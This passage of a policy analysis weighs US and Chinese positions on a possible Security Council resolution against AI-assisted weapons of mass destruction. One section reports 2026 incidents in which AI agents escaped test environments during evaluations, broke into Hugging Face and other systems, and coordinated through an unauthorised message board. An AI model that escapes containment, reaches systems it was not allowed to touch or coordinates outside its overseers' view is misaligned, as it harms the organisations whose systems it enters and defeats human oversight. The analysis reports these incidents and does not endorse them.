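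The five governments' views therefore overlap, but only narrowly. Britain, China, France and the United States have all acknowledged that AI could help malicious actors with biological weapons, and Russia has given no reason to think it would deny this. Nuclear weapons appear in the Chinese and American documents but not in the Seoul statement. None of these texts includes an estimate of how likely an attack is. Most of the published measurements come from American companies and research groups or from the British government. A Chinese or Russian diplomat who doubted these measurements could ask for tests that the Council's members design together.

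### The incidents of summer 2026

The Council took up AI in September 2026 because of events that did not involve WMD. In July Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and a few days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). The models had escaped from isolated test environments during an internal evaluation. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the models over five days. The UN's scientific panel found that they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

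More cases became public around the same time. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. On the day of the Council's briefing, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June. The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a database of health statistics.

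These incidents turned loss of control from a theoretical danger into a documented one, somewhat as Khan's activities did for nuclear smuggling. They also affected organisations that had not agreed to take any risk. But no terrorist directed the agents, and a rule against helping terrorists would not have stopped them. A government alarmed by the break-ins would probably ask for secure test environments and prompt accident reports rather than such a rule.

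Khan ran his smuggling network from Pakistan, which had no veto, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face break-in belonged to American companies. A draft that cited the break-in could therefore look like criticism of the United States, whose sponsorship made a binding text possible in 2004. The Trump administration might accept a text that, like Resolution 1540, blamed nobody, but it would have less reason to propose one.

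Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, Reuters reported. Governments could conclude that safeguards against misuse also hinder defenders, which would weaken the case for tighter controls. This cybersecurity objection has less force for biological weapons, because few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous instructions.

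The break-ins were the background to at least one agreement. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents in September. If the break-ins helped to produce it, the two leading AI powers responded by agreeing to deal with accidents between themselves, which did not require the Council.

### Whether agreement would take an attack

Many people believe governments will accept binding rules on AI only after an attack or a near miss. Resolution 1540 gives this view some support, since it probably would not have passed without the attacks of September 2001.

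However, a shock has often not been enough to produce a binding resolution. The Tokyo sarin attack of 1995 was the kind of event that Resolution 1540 later addressed, but the Security Council did not respond with an order to all states. The Japanese police could deal with the sect responsible, and no permanent member pressed for a worldwide rule the way the United States did after 2001.

Syria provides a sharper comparison because the Council responded differently to two attacks with the same weapon. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and in September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to carry it out. The resolution condemned the attack without saying who was responsible. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80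 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed a draft that condemned the attack and pressed the government to give investigators information about its military flights. Later that year Russia vetoed attempts to extend the mandate of the investigators, who had concluded that Syria was responsible.

The two cases differed in what Russia stood to gain, not in the outrage they caused. In 2013 Russia had helped to design a solution that spared its ally from blame and military strikes, but the 2017 draft offered it nothing similar. By the same logic, an AI-assisted attack might lead to agreement if it threatened all five governments, and to a veto if the evidence pointed to one of them or to a close partner.

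Investigators of an AI-enabled attack would also ask whose model had helped, so the evidence could point to more than one culprit. The home government of the company that made the model could condemn the attackers and still resist a resolution that seemed to blame the company. A biological attack might also be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak at first. In 2020, although COVID-19 was killing people in all five countries, the Council took until July to adopt a resolution on it, largely because the United States and China argued over the virus's origin and whether to mention the World Health Organization.

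The five would be most likely to agree after a plot by a group they all already regard as an enemy. A week after Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the Council unanimously adopted a resolution calling on states to fight the group, though it did not cite Chapter VII. If the police broke up an Islamic State plot to make a biological weapon with AI, the five could probably agree quickly to condemn it. They would still have to decide whether to respond by pursuing the plotters, guarding laboratory supplies or controlling the AI model. Only controlling the model would require them to accept new limits on their own AI companies.

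## What the United States wants

The US government was the chief sponsor of Resolution 1540 in 2004, and it still wants to keep WMD from terrorists. But it told the Security Council in 2025 and 2026 that it opposed global governance of AI. New limits on frontier models would fall mainly on American companies, which develop the most capable ones. The US vote on a draft resolution about AI-enabled WMD would probably depend on whether officials saw it mainly as a rule about weapons or about AI.

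### What American officials have rejected

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke for the United States in the open debate of September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, and he also rejected global governance of AI. He was not responding to a draft resolution about terrorists. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) contrasts his position with that of the many speakers who wanted formal limits on military uses of AI.

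Kratsios returned for France's briefing on frontier models on 23 September 2026. Dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in the Council or elsewhere, he said, according to the US mission's text of his speech, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he did not think worries about losing control of AI justified pausing its development or building new global structures around it. His concern about drift could cause trouble for a resolution's sponsor, because the United States could object to even a modest text over what might follow it.

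Trump had gone further in the General Assembly the day before, saying that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His reasons were that America was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

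These speeches follow the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said that too many international efforts on AI, including some at the United Nations, promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or reflected Chinese influence. It directed American officials to use their positions in international bodies to argue for innovation and counter authoritarian governments.

The administration has acted on this view even when no binding commitment was involved. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A year later the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's advisory scientific panel on AI. The United States has also left the World Health Organization, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, nearly half of them UN bodies.

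The administration still uses the UN Security Council when it sees an advantage. The United States has a veto there, whereas other governments can outvote it in most of the organisations it is leaving. In November 2025 the Council approved the administration's plan for Gaza, including an international stabilisation force, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

### The cost to American companies

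Unlike Resolution 1540, a resolution that required governments to test or restrict AI models would demand controls that US federal law does not already impose. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. If the administration voted for mandatory testing, it would be agreeing to reimpose a requirement it had removed.

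The resolution would also complicate the Trump administration's effort to overturn state AI laws. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of the state laws could cite a binding Council decision as evidence that such rules are necessary, and perhaps argue that the federal government was failing to meet an international obligation.

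Administration officials also see the American lead in AI as protection. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who has led the talks with China on AI, argues that keeping American companies ahead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, a rule that slowed American developers would damage security. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a better model does not stop a terrorist from using a worse one. But it helps explain why the administration might resist a testing rule even if it shared the rule's aim.

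Trump may see less danger than his officials do. In September 2026 ABC News reported that he continued to call fears about AI a "hoax". He seems to have meant broader warnings about AI, and the Action Plan's passages on pathogens remain his government's stated policy.

### Reasons to vote yes

The best reason to expect an American yes vote is that the administration treats biological misuse as a security problem. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries such as China and Iran. Such research can make pathogens more harmful or contagious. The Action Plan called for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and for the government to enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' promises.

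A resolution could build on this second measure by requiring all states to make DNA suppliers screen their customers. An AI model might help a terrorist design a pathogen, but the terrorist would still have to obtain biological material. The requirement would extend a control that the administration already favours, and it would place no duties on AI developers. Washington might find that easier to accept than a duty to test models, even if the preamble gave AI as the reason for acting.

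The United States could also use a binding resolution to press its rivals. American law cannot directly regulate a Chinese developer that works only in China, and a voluntary code would have no legal force. A Chapter VII resolution would oblige the Chinese government to act, and American diplomats could cite it whenever someone got dangerous help from a Chinese model.

However, this advantage depends on whether other governments comply. Under Resolution 1540 each state writes and enforces its own laws, so China could pass a rule and apply it loosely. To prevent that, the United States would need some outside check on Chinese laboratories and companies. China would insist on the same check in America, which would give it some leverage over American companies and impose international oversight that the Trump administration has said it will not accept.

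### The offer to verify the ban on biological weapons

Trump made one proposal that seems to point the other way. In his General Assembly speech of 23 September 2025, he said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed reckless experiments overseas for the COVID-19 pandemic, warned that many countries were continuing risky research, and said he hoped the United Nations could play a constructive role.

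The offer was surprising because in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking whether the convention's members comply. Governments had spent more than six years negotiating the system, which would have included declarations and visits to laboratories. The George W. Bush administration argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes. The convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no such system.

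Speaking in the Council the day after Trump's speech, Kratsios rejected centralised control of AI. This is compatible with Trump's proposal, which was to use AI to police weapons, because Kratsios was objecting to international bodies that would police AI. The two statements suggest that the administration could support UN action on biological weapons that treated AI as part of the solution.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software might search trade records, scientific papers or satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but it could not by itself settle the long-running dispute over who may enter a laboratory. The proposal would also have addressed a different problem from Resolution 1540, because the convention's members are states and verification would mainly check whether governments were violating it.

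Trump's idea for a verification system does not seem to have become a priority. Bessent did not mention it when he described, in November 2026, what the United States wanted to discuss with China, or when he later reported what Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed. Those talks were an obvious place to raise it, because no verification system could work without China. The administration could still present a detailed plan at the next review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, due by the end of 2027. That would be good evidence that Washington accepts international rules in this field, which Trump's speech alone does not show.

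### Talking to China instead

While Kratsios was arguing against global governance in New York, other officials were negotiating with Beijing. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, the subject on which the two sides were least likely to agree (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion at that round of trade talks as the first dialogue of its kind (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

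On the morning of his meeting with Xi on 24 September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports, however, that in the Chinese account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

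At the summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described the agreements in much the same way but used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence".

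Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as bringing no major breakthrough. It quotes a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make stability between the two countries more durable. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The AI channel is more like that memorandum than like Resolution 1540, because it is meant to stop an accident from turning into a confrontation and does not require either government to limit what its companies build.

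Bessent set out a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology. A Council resolution might require pre-release testing, so the administration's willingness to discuss it with its main competitor is notable. But the exchange would be voluntary, and each government could decide how much to reveal.

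A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, a government could decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Reports of the meeting do not describe a separate session between AI officials, so it is unclear whether the November round took place on its own or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. Two results came out of the leaders' meeting itself:

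- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI. He said that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He listed this among the main achievements of the trip, AsiaOne reports.

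The second result builds on a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement concerns terrorists. Xi's phrase about preventing misuse comes closest to the subject of a possible resolution, but the reported agreements contain no commitment on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in private hands.

A bilateral arrangement with China appeals to Washington because China is the only other country with comparable AI companies. It also creates no new institution and gives no role to the governments that asked for global rules in September, and Trump can revise or abandon it without a vote. But it covers only two countries. A group that wanted to misuse AI could work from a third country, with a model developed elsewhere, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have promised to act.

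The dialogue could still lead to a resolution, as talks between the United States and Russia led to the 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons. If American and Chinese officials agreed on a short text about AI and biological weapons, the other three permanent members would have little reason to object, and Washington could present the resolution as its own policy. But either government could equally use the dialogue as a reason to keep the Council out, by saying that the two countries were already dealing with the problem.

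In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### Which objections a narrow text would meet

American officials have made several objections at once, and a draft could satisfy some of them without satisfying all.

The objection to centralised control is the easiest to meet. Kratsios was opposing international bodies that would direct how countries develop AI, and a resolution like 1540 would not create one. It could require each state to outlaw the use of AI by non-state actors to acquire WMD and leave enforcement to governments. The United States already punishes private persons who develop or possess biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so it would need to change little or nothing in its laws.

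Trump's objection to regulation is harder to satisfy because it concerns a rule's effect on companies as well as who makes it. A resolution could require each government to ensure that developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. If Washington chose the tests and no foreigner saw the results, there would be no centralised control, but American companies would still have a new legal duty that originated in the Council. Limiting the resolution to non-state actors would avoid this problem only if it banned conduct by terrorists and placed no duties on developers.

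The United States also fears that the Council could adopt a harmless text one year and cite it the next as a reason for licensing or inspections. It could ask for limiting language and assurances like those that other governments obtained in 2004. Its veto would protect it against any later resolution it disliked, but would not stop a committee, the General Assembly or foreign courts from treating the first text as a precedent. American diplomats might therefore insist that the draft say nothing about how companies should develop AI, or that it avoid the word "governance".

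Trump's phrase about rejecting a global attempt to regulate AI could mean that the United States would block any draft resolution containing a rule on AI, whatever the rule was. His government's conduct suggests a narrower objection, since it blocked neither the counter-terrorism statement of September 2026 nor Resolution 2840 in December, both of which mention AI. But neither text put duties on AI developers.

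A narrow ban therefore has a reasonable chance of American support, or at least an abstention, if the United States helps write it. The United States has less reason to lead than it had in 2004, because such a ban would add little to existing law and could encourage governments that want more restrictions.

### What could change the American position

The president decides how the United States votes in the Council and, unlike with a treaty, does not need the Senate's consent. Congress can still make the decision politically harder. In July 2015 members of both parties protested when the Obama administration let the Council endorse the nuclear agreement with Iran before Congress had finished reviewing it. A resolution that seemed to impose AI regulation on the country without a vote in Congress would probably draw similar protests.

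Congress would also have to pass laws to put many of the new duties into effect. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that private citizens could not enforce a Council resolution on Namibia in American courts. A president can use existing law to apply economic sanctions that the Council orders, but that law was not written for domestic testing of AI models. Unless another statute authorized a federal agency to enforce a duty on developers, the United States could vote for that duty and then be unable to carry it out.

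New legislation could instead make a yes vote easier. In September 2025 two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a government testing programme. If Congress passed such a law, a Council resolution requiring model testing would add no new duty for American companies and would hold their foreign competitors to the same rule. That would put the United States close to where it stood in 2004. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

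The companies' influence is less predictable. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that a few firms should not set the limits on AI by themselves. Their support for a resolution would weaken the argument that it was an attack on American industry, and might persuade officials that common rules would protect careful companies from less careful rivals. Yet ABC News points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week after calling for a slower pace, and their requests did not change Kratsios's position that day. Other developers may prefer no rule, and the administration could listen to them.

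A change of president would probably matter more. Under Biden, the United States sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024. Chairing the Council's meeting that December, Blinken warned that AI could threaten international peace and security, for instance by making cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). The British representative thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. But even Biden's government offered the Council voluntary commitments rather than a binding rule, so a Democratic successor might drop the hostility to global governance and still hesitate to accept duties for American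 companies.

The decision is Trump's until the next president takes office in January 2029, and his statements have varied. Eight weeks after saying he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, he endorsed minimum guardrails with Xi. BigGo Finance reports that he also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. A sponsor who wanted his vote would do better to offer a short ban on terrorist weapons, preferably one he could announce himself, than a framework for AI safety.

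## What China wants

China's public position on AI is nearly the opposite of America's. In September 2026, while Kratsios was warning the Security Council against global governance, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a global framework with the United Nations as its main channel. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two AI superpowers as answering France "from opposite positions". But Chinese officials seldom say which part of the UN they mean. China could want a framework that all governments negotiate over several years and still not accept an order under Chapter VII.

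### What China means by governance through the UN

President Xi Jinping announced China's main proposal, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in October of that year. In the text published by the foreign ministry, China asked countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It also supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The initiative does not mention the Security Council or binding law. China wanted governments to decide by consensus, take "a gradual approach" and respect differences between national policies. It proposed a system for testing AI according to risk, but did not specify who would run it or what would happen to a country that refused to take part.

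Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points include testing AI systems, managing them according to their risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan relies on three non-binding General Assembly initiatives for international rules: the Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The 2026 Shanghai conference produced the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

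Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still deciding on its leadership and governance, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Fudan University (2026) lists Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania among the countries that signed on 31 July.

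The new organisation fits awkwardly with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel. Its members have committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is independent of the UN and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. It might one day train officials to carry out a Council resolution, but it cannot replace one because it has no authority over non-members.

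In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China wants arms control to advance gradually, on terms that every party accepts, and opposes moving it out of the UN. It also accuses a handful of countries of using non-proliferation as a pretext to restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Chinese diplomats make this complaint in nearly everything they have said about AI, and it probably matters more to China's vote than any general view of the UN.

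### What China has told the Council

China made its most relevant statement at a briefing on Resolution 1540, rather than at one of the Council's meetings on AI. On 16 March 2026, Fu named AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology as sources of risk. He said all countries should strengthen their oversight of them to stop non-state actors "from abusing these technologies for proliferation activities", according to the UN Security Council's automatic transcript. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) gives a similar account. The oversight Fu called for is close to the main duty that a resolution on AI-enabled WMD would impose.

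However, Fu only recommended this duty and did not propose that the Council order it. He said that member states are mainly responsible for carrying out Resolution 1540, and that the UN should promote standards for new technologies that enjoy "broad consensus". In the same speech he opposed the abuse of export controls and unilateral sanctions in the name of national security or non-proliferation. A sponsor could cite his recommendation when asking for China's support, but would have to expect China to raise his other points in the negotiations.

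Chinese representatives have put more emphasis on access to technology in the Council's AI debates. China Daily (2024) reports that in December 2024 Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and said a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. At a Council meeting in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on AI governance, according to the foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

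At France's briefing in September 2026, Fu called for a determined fight against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. ABC News quotes his warning against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that would force other countries to take sides, and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony". He did not name these powers, but he was plainly referring to the United States.

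Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu made similar points on 24 November, when he asked governments to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers. These warnings are about who controls AI and who may buy it. They would give China a reason to oppose a draft that let some countries decide which AI technology others could have, but no reason to oppose a ban on terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

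### Why China might accept a binding rule

China has terrorist enemies of its own. Earlier on the day of Fu's March statement, the Council discussed Afghanistan, and China urged the Afghan authorities to fight Islamic State's local branch, al-Qaeda and the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group. It also named the Pakistani Taliban and the Balochistan Liberation Army. Militants in Pakistan have repeatedly killed Chinese workers. Beijing would not want any of these groups to obtain a toxin or a pathogen, whichever country's AI model had helped them.

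China also treats Resolution 1540 as part of the legal framework against proliferation, alongside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In June 2024 it held a training course with the 1540 Committee for officials from 27 countries, according to the *Statement by Counselor Wu Jianjian at the Open Briefing* (2024). Wu accepted that "essential" export controls were necessary for security. China would be unlikely to promote the resolution if it objected in principle to the Council making general rules.

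Existing Chinese law would make it easier for China to accept some duties on AI. Criminal law already punishes people who illegally make or trade toxic, radioactive or infectious materials. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. China therefore has a regulator used to supervising developers, whereas the Trump administration would have to create legal duties it has so far rejected.

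This advantage is limited because officials designed the Chinese rules largely to control what the public sees, including content that might undermine the state. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A Council order to test whether frontier models could help someone develop biological weapons could therefore require China to examine models outside its current rules and look for dangers those rules were not mainly designed to address. China would probably find it easy to accept a general duty to supervise AI, but much harder to accept a detailed testing standard.

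Chinese diplomats present their country as a spokesman for developing states, and some of those states want action. At the March briefing, Colombia warned that non-state actors could exploit gaps in regulation as dual-use technologies spread. Somalia said developing countries lacked money and technical knowledge, and asked for help meeting their duties under Resolution 1540. In September, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, told the Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe, according to ABC News.

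A draft that offered training and equipment would suit China well. China leads a UN group of governments interested in building AI capacity, and could provide some of the training itself. Fu told the group in May 2026 that governance had to keep pace with the technology (*Remarks*, 2026). Vetoing the text would also do China more diplomatic harm if the Council's African and Latin American members had sponsored it.

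### What China fears a rule would be used for

In 2004 China held up Resolution 1540 until the United States removed a clause on interdicting shipments. China had reason to be wary because in 1993 the United States had accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none of the chemicals. Chinese officials could cite the case as proof that American accusations about WMD can be wrong and that China suffers when they are.

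The equivalent risk in an AI resolution is that rules against misuse would be used to justify denying China technology. A draft might call on states to prevent transfers of advanced computing equipment that could help someone build a dangerous model. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, and it could cite such a paragraph as the Council's approval. China would have reason to object even if the paragraph began with "calls upon" and mentioned only terrorists, because an exporting government could always say it was worried about where the equipment would end up.

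A carefully written clause protecting peaceful uses might reduce this fear. The preamble of Resolution 1540 recognises that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation for peaceful purposes. China has also promoted General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology. The first passed in December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions and most Western governments opposed. Fu praised these resolutions in March 2026, so China would probably want similar language in a resolution on AI. The United States might resist strong wording, since China could use it to argue that chip controls were illegitimate.

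Outside inspection would be another difficulty, because China would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors at its AI companies. In its white paper, China says that even nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. It does not reject outside checks in every case, since it supports negotiating a binding system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. But the United States has opposed such a system since 2001, so China has never had to show that it would let the inspectors in.

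Chinese officials would also have reason to prefer the General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority and the other permanent members cannot veto texts that China shapes. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, with US support, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. CGTN's *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA* (2024) reports that Fu introduced it. Wu told the 1540 Committee that year that developing countries considered universal agreements, negotiated multilaterally, the best way to deal with proliferation.

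This preference is not fixed. China voted for Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and it has a veto in the Council but not in the Assembly. If the United States and others were determined to write binding rules on AI and WMD, China might decide it could protect itself better in the Council than in talks among a smaller group of Western allies.

### How China has voted on weapons of mass destruction

China's voting record on WMD is more varied than its speeches. These are some of the main votes, with Russia's for comparison:

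| Date | Proposal | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2022 | Resolution 1540 and the renewal of its committee | In favour | In favour |
| 2006–2010 | Sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme | In favour | In favour |
| 2006–2017 | Sanctions on North Korea | In favour | In favour |
| February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria | Against | Against |
| April 2017 | Condemning the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun | Abstained | Against |
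| October–November 2017 | Extending the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria | Abstained | Against |
| May 2022 | Tighter sanctions on North Korea | Against | Against |
| November 2022 | Russia's proposed inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine | In favour | In favour |
| March 2024 | Extending the North Korea panel | Abstained | Against |
| April 2024 | WMD in outer space | Abstained | Against |
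| September 2025 | Delaying the return of UN sanctions on Iran | In favour | In favour |

China's votes on North Korea show that it will sometimes accept binding obligations that burden it. In 2017 it voted to ban North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, although China was by far North Korea's largest trading partner. It wanted to restrain North Korea's nuclear tests, which took place near the Chinese border and gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces in the region. So the light burden of Resolution 1540 cannot be the only reason China supports rules on WMD.

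Even then, China bargained over enforcement. When the Council first imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, voted in favour but stated reservations about inspecting cargo. In September 2017 an American draft would have let states use force to inspect certain ships on the high seas. After China and Russia objected, the final text called for inspections with the consent of the country whose flag the ship flew, and both voted for it. As in 2004, China accepted the obligation after the sponsors had weakened its enforcement.

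China has since become less willing to sanction governments. In May 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing tighter sanctions on North Korea after missile launches, the first time either country had vetoed such a resolution. China argued that more pressure would not bring North Korea back to talks. In September 2025 China and Russia tried to delay the return of sanctions on Iran by six months, but won only four votes. Both cases involved a Chinese partner under American pressure, and China's relations with the United States were much worse than in 2006.

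China has abstained when Russia, defending itself or the Syrian government, vetoed drafts on chemical attacks, the North Korea panel and weapons in space. Russia's veto was enough to defeat each draft, so China could withhold its support from the West without sharing fully in the blame. But China does not always leave the veto to Russia. In February 2017 it joined Russia in vetoing a draft that would have imposed sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria.

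A resolution on AI and non-state actors could resemble texts China has supported or ones it has not, depending on how the sponsors wrote it. China voted for Resolution 1540 and for every renewal of its committee, and none of those texts named a country. But in April 2024 it abstained on a neutrally worded draft about outer space because it considered the text incomplete. A draft that penalized governments for failing to control their AI companies would be more like the sanctions China has opposed since 2022. China might well abstain again if the draft followed an accusation against Russia.

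### A real offer or a bid for influence

Observers disagree about how seriously to take China's multilateral language. Chinese officials say China is offering to share a technology that the United States wants to keep for itself and its allies. Some Chinese scholars agree. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the new AI organisation strengthens the voice of the Global South, and notes that China offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. The training would be useful to those countries even if China also wanted their goodwill.

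Others think China is trying to lead in setting rules for emerging fields, including AI. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, compares China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025. The 2025 paper is the first with a full chapter on leading security governance in these fields. *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, makes the same comparison in nearly the same words and concludes that China openly intends to shape the fields' norms and rules. The Trump administration's Action Plan also complained that Chinese influence had shaped some international work on AI.

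The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* gives a different reason for scepticism. It says the white paper "tries hard" to reconcile China's growing nuclear arsenal with its claim to pursue arms control responsibly. This is a reasonable warning against judging China by its declarations, but it is less relevant to a resolution on non-state actors, which would leave China's arsenal unaffected, as Resolution 1540 did.

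Both interpretations can be right, because a government can make a sincere offer that also improves its position. The terms of China's AI proposals somewhat favour the second interpretation. None of the proposals would require China to open its laboratories or accept a decision it disliked, and the one new institution they have produced is in Shanghai. But China has supported Resolution 1540 for more than twenty years, through several changes in its relations with the United States. Its diplomats connected AI to that resolution in March 2026, at a meeting where there was little publicity to gain.

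American opposition also allows China to call for global governance without having to agree to any particular form of it. As long as the United States rejects the idea, nobody will ask China to vote on a binding text. If the Trump administration proposed a short ban on terrorists using AI to make WMD, China would have to agree or badly damage its claim to be the more cooperative power. Such a proposal might therefore be the best way to find out which interpretation is right.

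### Whether China would veto alone

China rarely casts a veto alone. It did so in 1972 to keep Bangladesh out of the UN, in support of Pakistan, and in 1997 and 1999 against peacekeeping missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, two countries that had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China let the Guatemalan mission go ahead ten days after its veto, once the two governments settled their differences. It cast all its other public vetoes through 2024 together with Moscow.

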